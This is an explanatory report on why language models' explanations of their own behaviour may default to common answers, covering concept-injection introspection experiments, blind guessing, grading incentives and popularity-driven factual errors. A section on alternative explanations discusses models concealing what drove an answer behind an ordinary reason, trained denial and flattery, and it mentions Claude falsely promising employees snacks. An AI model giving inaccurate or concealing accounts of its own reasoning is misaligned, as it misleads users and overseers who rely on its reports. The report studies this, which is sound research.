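# Frequency priors in language models' explanations of their own behavior

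## What self-explanations are and what a default answer would look like

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions about themselves as fluently as questions about anything else. A model can give a reasonable-sounding answer when a user asks why it chose one option over another or what is going on inside it. That answer is usually hard to check because nobody knows the right answer. Experimenters get around this by putting something inside the model themselves and then asking the model about it.

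Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used concept injection on two large open models, Qwen and Llama. They added the pattern for a particular word to a model's internal numbers, told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. Their grading instructions include an example in which the injected word is "algorithms" and the response reports an injected thought about "apple". The grader is to credit the detection and mark the name wrong. The example is an illustration, not a transcript, but it is a fair one because "apple" was the most frequent wrong guess of both models.

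Apples have no obvious connection to algorithms, so the model may have detected that something was odd, had no information about which word was involved, and given a stock answer. If the same thing happens when a model explains a medical recommendation or a rejected loan, the reader learns the typical reasons for such decisions but very little about that particular decision.

### How a model answers, and how it then explains the answer

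A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple arithmetic units arranged in layers. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until the answer is complete. Each run is called a forward pass, and the numbers the network computes during it are called activations.

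Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict how documents continue, including news articles, code and forum conversations. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* compares the result to a very sophisticated autocomplete engine, and adds that predicting human text well requires being able to imitate the people in it. Post-training then adjusts the network so that it continues a dialogue the way a knowledgeable, helpful assistant would. On Anthropic's account, post-training refines a human-like character that the network could already play. Anthropic is unsure how complete this theory is. It gives the example of Claude falsely promising employees that it would bring them snacks itself, dressed in a blazer and a red tie, an oddly specific claim of the kind a person might make.

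Neither stage gives the model a description of its own workings. The strategies a model learns are encoded in the billions of computations it performs for every word it writes, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes them as inscrutable even to the developers. The training text cannot provide that description, since people wrote most of it before the model existed, but it does contain an enormous number of explanations people gave of their own behavior.

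When a user asks a model why it gave an answer, the network runs again on a text that includes the answer and the new question. Eftekharizadeh (2026) points out in *What Would Falsify It?* that nothing guarantees this new computation draws on whatever drove the decision. The model could build a plausible story from the answer alone, much as a stranger could after reading the same transcript.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) go further in *From Plausible to Actionable*, arguing that language models lack access to the processes that generate their outputs. This is too strong as a general claim. Most current models are transformers, which store intermediate results for earlier tokens and use them when processing later ones. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) planted a concept in a model only while it processed the opening of a conversation, then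 asked the model about it. With a suitable prompt, the planting still shifted the answer.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found something similar in Claude by inserting an out-of-place word, "bread", as Claude's reply. Claude then said the word was an accident. When Lindsey also added "bread" to the activations before the reply, Claude accepted the word as intended. So a self-explanation can draw on the earlier computation, though it doesn't have to.

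### Introspection, confabulation and default answers

From here on, a self-explanation is whatever a model outputs when someone asks why it produced an output or what state it is in. Its faithfulness is the degree to which it names what drove the output. Herrewijnen and colleagues contrast this with plausibility, or how convincing an explanation looks or how closely it resembles human reasoning. A model can faithfully report bad reasoning, or give a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with what drove the output.

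In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) give an example of a convincing self-explanation. They asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and under revision it claimed to have "read the poem aloud several times", which it had no means of doing. Comșa and Shanahan conclude that the report most likely mimics the human self-reports in the training data. This is confabulation, a sincere-sounding report about oneself that is not based on the state or cause it describes. People also confabulate, as Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) note in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, drawing on the psychological literature.

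A confabulated report can still be true. Gemini also mentioned choosing a simple rhyme scheme, and anyone reading the poem can see that it rhymes in couplets. Lindsey gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer because it learned the phrase in training. Introspection here therefore means a report about an internal state that is accurate *because* it causally depends on that state, so a different state would have led to a different report.

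Researchers disagree about what else introspection requires. Lindsey requires that the influence stay internal, without passing through text the model has already written, and that the network register a fact about its own state before reporting it. Lindsey's experiments do not show the second condition directly. Comșa and Shanahan are more permissive and count it as introspection when Gemini correctly judges its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choice is, from how adventurous its recent text has been. Anyone else could make the same estimate from that text, so Gemini lacks privileged access in this case, meaning knowledge of itself that an outsider with the same text and behavior would not have.

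Singh and colleagues set the strictest standard, requiring both privileged access and evidence that the network represents its own states as states. They note that a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity passes a threshold would be reliable without monitoring anything in that sense. The weaker notion is mostly enough here, because any causal link from a state to the content of the report could make the report differ from a stock answer.

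That stock answer is the default answer, the one a model gives to a kind of question when nothing about the particular case guides it. Gemini's six steps look like one, because most of the list could stay the same if rivers replaced the elephants. The broader tendency behind such answers is a frequency prior, a tendency to favor whatever was common in training. It can bias a report even when the model has some evidence about the case.

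This report examines the claim that the weaker a model's evidence about itself, the more its self-explanations follow what is common. If the claim is true, a model with strong evidence should lean very little toward the common explanation, and a model with no evidence should give that explanation by default. Correct answers in ordinary cases are weak evidence for or against the claim, because the common reason is often the real one, so cases where the real reason is unusual are more informative.

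### Four things "common" can mean

Frequency can mean how often a word occurs in text. "Apple" makes up 0.003% of the words in the count that Lederman and Mahowald consulted. "Mother" and "water", both in their pool of planted concepts, are much more frequent in everyday English, so a model that just favored frequent words would not have guessed "apple".

"Common" can also mean the usual answer to a certain kind of question, which depends heavily on the wording. With no concept planted, Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97% as the reply to "Name a word", but only 2.4% when asked to pick a random word. "What word are you thinking of?" sounds closest to a question about an inner state, and there "apple" falls below 0.01% and the likeliest reply begins with "Hello". Llama gives "apple" 0.01% for "Name a word" and ranks "Cloud" higher, yet "apple" is its top wrong guess once a concept has been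 planted. At least for Llama, then, the usual answer to a similar-looking question does not reliably predict the wrong guess. Lederman and Mahowald leave open where the habit of guessing "apple" comes from.

A default answer could also be the most typical member of a category, such as an apple for fruit. Psychologists in the 1970s found that the items people rate as good examples of a category are also the ones they tend to name when listing its members. They found no relation between these ratings and word frequency. But almost any answer is typical of something. "Apple" might be a typical fruit, a typical noun or a typical thing to think about, so anyone who uses typicality to explain an error has to name the category before looking at the answers.

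Finally, a default might be concrete. A word's concreteness is how far it names something that can be seen or touched, as rated by people on a standard scale. "Xylophone" is concrete, but it is rare and few people's first idea of an instrument. Frequent words can also be abstract, such as "truth". The same applies to longer explanations. If a model justified every choice by saying it had "weighed the relevant factors", its answer would be very common but not concrete. The blazer and the reading aloud are concrete, but two anecdotes are not enough to show that defaults generally are.

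### Other explanations of a wrong self-report

A frequency prior is one possible explanation for a model's wrong answer about itself. There are at least five others, and they predict different errors.

| Explanation | What happens | Errors to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency prior | The model has little evidence about its state and outputs what is common | The same few answers whatever the state, and more of them as the evidence weakens |
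| Real access with noise | The state shapes the report, but imperfectly | Near misses, and correct picks from a list more often than chance |
| Flattery of the asker | The answer follows what the asker seems to believe or want | Errors that move with the asker's hints while the state stays fixed |
| Trained denial | Post-training has taught the model to disclaim inner states | A uniform "no", while measurements inside the network still find the signal |
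| Concealment | The model has the information and withholds it | Errors where a true answer would be costly, and true answers elsewhere |
| Artifact of the experiment | The intervention or the wording produces the answer | The same answer when the question is absurd, concerns someone else, or follows a change to the prompt alone |

Noise is the hardest of these to separate from a prior, because both can affect the same answer. A noisy signal combined with a bias toward common words would produce near misses that are also common words. There is certainly some signal, since Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that the late layers of a smaller Qwen model identified several of nine planted concepts from a list far more often than chance.

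Grading can hide such a signal. Lederman and Mahowald's grading instructions count "weather" as correct when the planted word is "lightning", and reserve "wrong" for answers with no connection in meaning. Wrong guesses are therefore unrelated to the planted word partly because of how they were graded, which makes the lack of relation weaker evidence against noisy access than it first appears. The better evidence is that correct answers were rare even though near misses counted as correct.

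Herrewijnen and colleagues list flattery, a familiar failing of chatbots, among the sources of coherent but misleading reasons. Flattery often leads to the same answer as a frequency prior, because the person asking usually expects the common reason. To tell the two apart, an experimenter needs an asker who expects an uncommon one. Flattery is a poor explanation for "apple", because the prompt contains no hint of fruit.

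Trained denial also overlaps with the prior, since "no" may be the default answer to questions about inner states. The difference is that a network trained to deny may still hold the information. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a model whose most likely answer was "no" whether or not they had planted anything, although its middle layers clearly showed when they had. Lindsey reports that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and that variants trained to avoid refusals did better. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

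The transcript is even less help in detecting concealment. Lindsey speculates that better introspection could make deception easier. When an explanation omits a hint that demonstrably changed the answer, the computation that produced the explanation may never have used the hint, or may have used it without naming it. Eftekharizadeh observes that these two cases look identical from outside. A model hiding something would also do well to give the most ordinary reason available. Still, it is hard to see what a model would gain by hiding "algorithms" behind "apple".

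The possibility of an artifact is more worrying. Singh and colleagues used only the prompt to push four open models toward a concept, and the models still frequently reported an injection. Lederman and Mahowald planted concepts in Qwen and asked it whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. At one setting, Qwen answered yes in 16% of its coherent responses, though it always answered no when they had planted nothing.

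Another control question, "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", bears directly on the apple answers. Qwen normally answers no, but with concepts such as "editor" or "statement" planted, it answered yes about 23% of the time. Planting almost any concept seems to push this model toward fruit, even when the question is not about injected thoughts. Some of the apple answers may therefore come from the disturbance itself, and a default that appears only in a disturbed network would matter little for the explanations that ordinary users read.

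## Why an uncertain model would give a common answer

Ordinary training should make a model tend toward common answers, even when its network has not been disturbed, because when it cannot work out the right answer to a question, it can still learn which answers are usually right.

### The blind guess

The idea comes from work on factual errors by Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. Fine-tuning shows a model questions with target answers and adjusts the network to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its answers are from the targets. Some of the questions concern things the model never picked up in pretraining, such as the plot of an obscure film. The model has nothing that connects these questions to their answers, so it struggles to learn them one by one. It can still reduce its total loss by learning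 what the answers look like as a group. Kang and colleagues call this a "blind guess". In symbols:

$$Q^{*}=\arg\min_{Q}\sum_{i\in U}\mathcal{L}(Q,s_i)$$

Here $U$ is the set of unfamiliar examples, $s_i$ is the target answer for example $i$ (or the rule for rewarding answers to it), $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $Q$ is a distribution over possible answers. The sum does not depend on the questions, so the formula gives the single distribution that has the lowest total loss when the model uses it to answer every unfamiliar question. Kang and colleagues predicted that a fine-tuned model would fall back on this distribution whenever a new question was also unfamiliar.

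They tested this on Llama 2 7B, a small open model, with multiple-choice exam questions from a benchmark called MMLU and short trivia questions from TriviaQA. They scored each question's unfamiliarity by how badly the model did on it before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned one model on MMLU questions whose correct letters were spread evenly over A to D. For another, the training answers to the unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. Both models favored the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model moved toward 25% for each letter and the second toward half B and half C, whatever the right answer was.

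On TriviaQA, a model trained only on true answers gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. When Kang and colleagues relabeled the unfamiliar training examples "I don't know", the model increasingly gave that response instead. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels to random training examples, the model's answers no longer tracked its knowledge. The effect therefore depends on which examples carry the label, not only on how many do.

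Rewards had the same effect. Kang and colleagues gave models 2 points for a correct answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. On unfamiliar questions, the models guessed when they also lost 3 points for declining to answer, and declined when there was no penalty for it. A random guess on a four-option question earns −1.75 points on average, which is better than −3 and worse than 0.

Kang and colleagues do not discuss self-explanations, but their account extends naturally to them. If nothing in the network connects the question "Why did you do that?" to the actual cause, every such question is unfamiliar in their sense, and the best a model can learn is the kind of answer people usually give. This is less certain for a model with some information about itself, because they leave open what happens with partly familiar questions.

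An experiment on how models learn facts hints that partial self-knowledge might produce confident, particular errors instead of common ones. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on biographies of invented people. The models first learned how common each birthplace or employer was overall. Their loss then plateaued at the level this knowledge allows, and only later did they learn facts about individuals. As soon as they did, they also became overconfident about people who were not in the training data, instead of falling back on the overall frequencies.

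### An example with three reasons

Suppose a model recommends rejecting loan applications. The reason is low income in 50% of the explanations it learned from, high debt in 30% and a short credit history in 20%. Assume for now that the same percentages hold for the model's own decisions, and that it has no information about which reason applies in a given case.

Pretraining uses log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually came next. It penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A model that put 99% on low income and split the rest evenly would have an average loss of about 2.65, compared with 1.03 for a model that gave the true shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. No other distribution has a lower average loss. A model that picks its answers at random in proportion to those shares is right 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²).

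Real models only approximate this. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes thousands of small models fitted to samples from an artificial language of known diversity. Most were less diverse than the language, although very small samples could make them more diverse.

A model rewarded for single correct answers does best with a different strategy, which is to name low income every time. That answer is right 50% of the time, and shifting any probability to another reason lowers the average reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that maximizing expected reward causes this kind of narrowing by itself, even when several outcomes are valid.

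The software that picks the words can also narrow the answers. At a sampling temperature $T$, it raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so they add up to one. A temperature of 0.7 turns probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent into about 57, 28 and 15 percent.

| How the model answers | Low income | High debt | Short history | How often it is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
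| Samples from the learned shares | 50% | 30% | 20% | 38% |
| Samples at temperature 0.7 | 57% | 28% | 15% | 40% |
| Always names the most common reason | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Each step toward the common answer makes the model right more often but its explanation less informative. In the last row, the explanation is the same for every applicant.

### How much evidence it takes to leave the default

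Now suppose the network does hold some trace of what drove the decision. Bayes' rule gives the best way to combine that evidence $e$ with the prior:

$$\frac{P(\text{history}\mid e)}{P(\text{income}\mid e)}=\frac{0.2}{0.5}\times\frac{P(e\mid \text{history})}{P(e\mid \text{income})}$$

A short credit history is a better answer than low income only if the evidence favors it by more than 2.5 to 1. The threshold against high debt is 1.5 to 1. If the evidence favors credit history over both alternatives by 2 to 1, the probabilities are about 42% for income, 25% for debt and 33% for history. The best single answer is then low income, which is wrong, even though the trace points to the right reason. At 4 to 1, credit history reaches 50% and becomes the best answer.

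A frequency prior should matter less as evidence gets stronger, and unusual causes are the hardest to report. If low income accounts for 50% of explanations and another reason accounts for 1%, the evidence must favor the other reason by more than 50 to 1 before it becomes the more likely explanation.

These thresholds are for an ideal reasoner, and actual models sometimes need more. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong et al., 2026) describes someone who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Many models say to walk, because short distances usually go with walking, even though the car has to get there too. On 500 everyday questions with this kind of trap, the error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. In a second test, models had to pick which of two similar scientists fit a description, and they made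 many of their mistakes even when they answered correctly about the deciding fact when asked about it separately.

Hu and colleagues explain these errors with a theorem in which the model gives the more frequent association. But the theorem assumes that the prompt does not shift the odds between the two candidates, so it describes what happens when a model ignores evidence but does not show that models ignore it. The error rates are better support, because they suggest that a model can have the relevant information and still answer from the prior. The same could happen with information about its own states.

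### Grading that rewards guessing

An uncertain model could also say that it is uncertain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that both stages of training make this less likely.

Kalai and colleagues' argument about pretraining rests on calibration, which means that a model's probabilities match how often things turn out to be true. Training with log loss pushes models toward calibration. A calibrated model that does not know someone's birthday spreads its probability over plausible dates, so it often produces a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice its rate of misjudging whether statements are valid, minus terms that are small in cases like birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Reasons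 for a decision pose a similar problem, since a true reason and a false one can look equally plausible in writing.

Post-training could fix this, but most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a mistake or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than a fraction $t$ confident, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for mistakes. In the loan example, a penalty of one point makes naming low income as good as "I don't know", and any larger penalty makes it worse.

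The later journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, adds an experiment on 4,326 factual questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. As a simple safeguard, each model answered twice and declined if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, from 49% to 42% for GPT-5, so a developer who selects for accuracy would reject it. The models also guessed too much when the instructions penalized mistakes heavily. With a penalty equivalent to three or nine points per error, all four scored below zero and would have done better by never answering.

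This argument applies only indirectly to self-explanations. Factual benchmarks have an answer key, but there is rarely one for why a model did something, so a model would have to carry over a habit of guessing that it learned elsewhere. People can judge whether an explanation sounds good, and those judgments enter training in a different way.

### Preference training and typical text

In preference training, people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, maximizes a reward that predicts these preferences, minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people favor familiar-sounding text and that this bias narrows the range of answers models give.

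They write the reward as the true usefulness of an answer plus $\alpha$ times the logarithm of its probability under the original model, which stands in for how typical it is. To estimate $\alpha$, they took 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had judged equally correct and checked whether the more typical answer got the higher helpfulness rating. It tended to. The analysis in *Verbalized Sampling* puts $\alpha$ at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model measures typicality. When several answers are equally useful, training then leads to

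$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, $\pi^*$ is the trained one and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. This has the same form as lowering the temperature. If $\alpha/\beta$ is 0.43, the three reasons end up at the same 57/28/15 as before, and if $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, low income rises to about 66%.

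The formula sharpens whichever self-explanation the original model already favored in that context. If internal evidence has made credit history the most likely answer, sharpening makes it even more likely. Typicality bias in this form therefore does not raise the 2.5-to-1 threshold, but it does make the model less likely to mention a reason that falls short of it.

A rater who finds low income more convincing would do more damage, because that preference would apply in every case, even when the evidence favors another answer. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) shows how the same training objective amplifies small differences in reward. In the notation above, a reward gap of $\Delta$ between two answers multiplies their odds by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. A gap of $\beta$ would raise the threshold in the loan example from 2.5 to about 6.8. This is only a mathematical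 prediction, because no experiment here measures such a gap for explanations of a model's own behavior.

Preference training is probably not the main source of narrow answers in every model. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed versions of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish its intermediate stages. The version trained on worked-out reasoning lost 62% of its original diversity of meaning during supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers, and another 4% during preference training. The version trained on broader data lost 38% and 23% in those stages. A version that went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the differences more to the training data than to the method. For instance, all the example answers for the reasoning version came from just two other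 models.

### When a prior becomes a bias

If the learned shares are correct, as assumed in the example so far, relying on the prior is the best an uncertain model can do, and it would be unfair to call this a bias. Doctors do the same when they suspect a common disease first.

The model learns these shares from pretraining text, which contains people's explanations of people's behavior. The same reasons may not operate in a neural network, or may operate in different proportions, so a model that follows its training perfectly can still mislead the person who asked. Suppose income is actually behind 20% of the model's rejections, debt behind 30% and credit history behind 50%. Always naming low income would then be right only 20% of the time, which is worse than picking one of the three at random. Sampling from the learned shares would be right 29% of the time.

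Some causes may be missing from human explanations. A model might favor an option because it came first in the list. This effect is common enough that Dierking and colleagues show their answer options in both orders to cancel it out. Loan officers, however, rarely write that they rejected an application because of its place in the pile. If a cause has almost no probability in the prior, the model would need overwhelming evidence to name it. People confabulate too, so the explanations in the training text may be wrong even about the people who wrote them.

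Whether a prior misleads depends on the kind of decision and has to be tested. If a model learned to make a decision from people, along with their explanations for it, the common reason may often be correct. A model's reports about its activations are a harder case, because people have no activations to report on and the closest human text is about thoughts and feelings.

### What the theory leaves open

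These arguments don't favor concrete answers over abstract ones. A model guessing blindly would give the most common answer, even if that answer is abstract. Grading does favor *specific* answers, since "September 30" can earn a point where "sometime in autumn" might not, but a specific answer can still be abstract, as a date is.

The best evidence that defaults can be abstract comes from *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), which asked 105 language models for a single word in 96 different ways. When asked simply to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. "Apple" came second with about 5%, and "ephemeral" was third. Most of the other requests named a category, such as trees or tools, where only a concrete answer made sense, so they provide little evidence about whether defaults tend to be concrete.

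The census also shows, on a larger scale than "apple," that the usual answer need not be the most frequent word. In just 14 of the 96 categories, the models' most common answer was also the most frequent of the words they gave. "Serendipity" ranked 113th of 122 in frequency. The models did tend to give more frequent words more often, but a program that picked among the same words in proportion to their frequency would have given the models' most common answer 12% of the time on average, compared with the 63% that Parikh observed.

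Asking for a less obvious answer may not help much. When Parikh asked 44 of the models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan. Similarly, a user who presses a model for less obvious reasons for its behavior might get the one that models usually give when asked for a less obvious reason.

The theory also allows different models to have different defaults. Parikh compared two DeepSeek models that share a pretrained base, and their most frequent answers differed in 40 of the 96 categories. In the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo, "serendipity" never came up before post-training, was the top answer at 14% after supervised fine-tuning, and fell to 2% by the end. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, changing the labels was enough to replace a guess with "I don't know". A trained denial of inner states could be the same kind of default.

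A default can also become strong enough to override information in the prompt. Dierking and colleagues fine-tuned three models on everyday dilemmas, always toward one side of a cultural difference such as individualism versus collectivism. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions, even where they had originally leaned the other way. With more training, they increasingly chose it when prompted to answer from the opposite side, mostly because they had lost the ability to match answers to sides. Further fine-tuning on matching alone restored much of their ability to answer from the requested side and left the default largely in place. If the same holds for self-explanations, a developer could make a model more responsive to evidence about itself without changing the answer it gives when it has no such evidence.

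## Factual errors and the popularity of wrong answers

Experimenters can test for a frequency prior more easily in answers about the world than in answers about a model's own states, because they can look up the right answer and count how often it appears in text. If a model names the wrong director for a film, for example, they can check whether that person is better known than the real director. If models guess the way the blind-guess experiments suggest, the wrong name should usually be the more famous one.

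### Directors, singers and birthplaces

In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on three sets of questions: who directed a film (10,964 questions), who performed a song (2,157) and in which city a basketball player was born (13,309). They tested the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT and five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They couldn't see the training data, so they measured the popularity of a person or city by how many Wikipedia pages, across all languages, link to it. They also measured co-occurrence, the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject of the question and the answer, such as the film and the director.

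When ChatGPT was wrong, its answer was more popular than the right one in about 40% to 70% of cases, depending on the question set. Its answer co-occurred with the subject more often than the right one did in about 20% to 40% of cases. In the five open models, 44% to 79% of wrong answers were more popular than the right ones. Their wrong answers co-occurred more often with the subject in 5% to 16% of cases for films and songs, and in 33% to 47% for birthplaces.

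These percentages are hard to interpret because Ni and colleagues give no chance baseline. A model that named some other director at random would pick a more popular one about half the time, so a figure near 50% says very little. The birthplaces are more convincing, with 69% to 79% in the open models. ChatGPT's median popularity scores also show how much the three sets differ:

| ChatGPT's answers | Film directors | Song performers | Players' birthplaces |
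|---|---|---|---|
| Share correct | 94% | 72% | 35% |
| Popularity of the right answer, when ChatGPT gave it | 28 | 64 | 132 |
| Popularity of the right answer, when ChatGPT missed it | 21 | 31.5 | 75 |
| Popularity of the wrong answer it gave instead | 5 | 39 | 186 |
| Distinct answers among the wrong ones | 79% | 82% | 13% |

When ChatGPT named the wrong birthplace, its answers had a median popularity of 186, compared with 75 for the true birthplaces. ChatGPT leaned toward well-known cities, since guesses drawn at random from all the true birthplaces would have a median between 75 and 132. Some gap would exist even without this lean, because the model misses small towns more often than big cities, and almost any guess is more popular than a small town.

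ChatGPT also repeated many of its wrong birthplaces. Only 13% of the 8,667 were distinct, or about 1,150 cities. This repetition is the closest thing in the data to a default answer, though the answers were still spread over many cities. The contrast with films is also smaller than it appears, because ChatGPT gave only 828 wrong directors and a shorter list has fewer repeats.

For film directors, the pattern was reversed. The wrong directors had a median popularity of 5 and the right ones 21, so ChatGPT typically replaced a director with someone more obscure. Names missing from the databases may explain part of this. Ni and colleagues set the popularity of such names to zero when preparing data for their confidence analysis. If they did the same here, invented or garbled names would lower the median for wrong answers.

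Ni and colleagues conclude that models rely more on popular answers where they know less, because the models did so most on questions about birthplaces, where accuracy was lowest. A frequency prior would produce this pattern. But the evidence comes from only one of three question sets, and that set also differs from the others in asking for cities instead of people.

### Popular mistakes and confidence

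The models that Ni and colleagues tested were mostly confident even when they fell back on a common answer. Confidence here is the average probability a model gave to the tokens of its answer. On songs, the largest Qwen2.5 model averaged 84% confidence but was right 18.5% of the time.

They then tested which wrong answers the models gave with more confidence. On films and songs, confidence rose with co-occurrence in all six models, with correlations between 0.14 and 0.66 after controlling for the other popularity measures. An answer's own popularity was less consistently correlated with confidence. On films, the correlation was 0.19 to 0.31 in the open models but −0.11 in ChatGPT. For birthplaces, the link with co-occurrence disappeared, probably because most players share so few articles with any city that co-occurrence varied little.

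The correlation between confidence and co-occurrence among wrong answers persisted in larger models. In the Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, it was 0.20, 0.22 and 0.23 on films and 0.22, 0.25 and 0.24 on songs. The 14-billion-parameter model got more than twice as many films right as the smallest one, so extra size reduced the number of mistakes without making the model less confident in those with high co-occurrence. These models are small by current standards, and the results may not hold for the largest models available.

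The co-occurrence count predicted correctness better than the model's own confidence did. Used alone, it classified film answers as right or wrong with 88% accuracy, compared with 82% for confidence. Right answers usually appear with the film in many articles, and wrong answers often don't appear with it in any. These results are correlational, as Ni and colleagues point out, and Wikipedia is only a proxy for the models' training data.

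### When a common fact crowds out a rarer one

In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on artificial data so that they could control frequency directly. They built pairs of statements that share most of their wording but differ in a short part that determines the answer. For example, "Happy New" leads to "Year" and "Happy Groundhog" leads to "Day". The training data contained $m$ statements of the common kind and $n$ of the rare kind. Overshadowing occurs when a model is given the rare wording but still produces the common answer.

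They measured it with a relative rate $R$: how often the model gives the common answer to the rare wording, divided by how often it gives that answer to the common wording, where it is right. They found that

$$R(P)=\alpha\log\frac{P}{P_c},\qquad P=\frac{m}{n}$$

where $\alpha$ and $P_c$ are constants fitted to the data. Every doubling of the imbalance adds the same amount to $R$, so going from 2:1 to 4:1 does as much damage as going from 50:1 to 100:1, the highest ratio they tested. The formula can only hold over a limited range, since the rate cannot rise forever.

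Two other quantities followed the same kind of curve. One is the prompt's length divided by the length of its distinguishing part. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the distinguishing part is "singer", one token out of seven, so the ratio is 7. The other is model size, up to 13 billion parameters. Larger models overshadowed more. Zhang, Li and colleagues used curves fitted on the artificial data to predict error rates for models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences, with an average relative error of 8%.

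An ideal reasoner would make none of these mistakes, because the distinguishing words settle the answer however lopsided the prior is. Models can also miss facts that are not rare if a more common fact competes with them. One model answered the North Korea question with Kim Jong Un, and a Qwen model named Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian, as a famous African researcher in machine learning. GPT-4o correctly gave a dead cat in Schrödinger's box a 0% chance of being alive when the question was short, but 50% when a longer description surrounded the word "dead". These are single examples from models that newer ones have since replaced.

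The distinguishing words often still have some effect inside the network. Zhang, Li and colleagues compared a model's predictions with and without a word in the prompt, then amplified the difference the word made. On their artificial facts, this raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B, a small open model, from 21.6% to 49.5%.

### Fame or association

A common answer can be one that is famous in general or one that often appears with something in the question. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) describes models that pick well-known wrong options over less-known right ones in multiple-choice questions, where the model doesn't have to think of candidates. In one example, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois (popularity score 1.00) over the correct answer, Marie de' Medici (0.356).

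Hu and colleagues found the opposite in their test with pairs of similar scientists, where a single fact rules one of them out. They scored every scientist's fame by the views, length and external links of the person's Wikipedia page. The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61% of the 2,925 questions but in only 45% to 57% of the errors. All four model families, with both low and high reasoning effort, erred less often when the wrong candidate was more famous. GPT with high effort erred in 8.2% of those cases and 13.5% of the others.

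Fame may make a wrong answer both more likely to be chosen and easier to rule out. One question describes a physicist who never received the Nobel Prize and offers Albert Einstein and Edward Witten as answers. A model that favors famous names would choose Einstein, but his prize is also very well known. This strong evidence against Einstein could hide the model's prior toward famous names.

A further analysis by Hu and colleagues makes this less likely. They looked at questions where a model had only one of the two supporting facts right, so its knowledge did not determine the answer. The models chose the more famous scientist in 45% to 50% of these cases. This figure is a little low partly because the right answer is usually the less famous person, but there is no sign that the models favored fame. Hu and colleagues conclude that the errors come from specific associations, such as the one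 between a scientist and an award, although they could not measure how often these associations occurred in training.

Adding both scientists' profiles to the prompt removed nearly all of the errors. With only the two names, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37%. With the profiles, the worst model erred 3.4% of the time, and six of the eight model settings made no errors.

### Wrong answers that barely use the subject

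In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) separated two kinds of error by intervening in the network. They gave 12,293 prompts, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of", to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They blocked the connections through which the subject's name influences the answer and measured how much the models' predictions changed.

They called an error associated if the wrong answer depended on the name more than correct answers do on average, and unassociated otherwise. For example, a model might make an associated error by giving Chicago as Obama's birthplace, because the two often appear together for other reasons. A model that has no information about Brenda Johnston might make an unassociated error by outputting Portland, which has little to do with her but is a typical completion of "was born in the city of".

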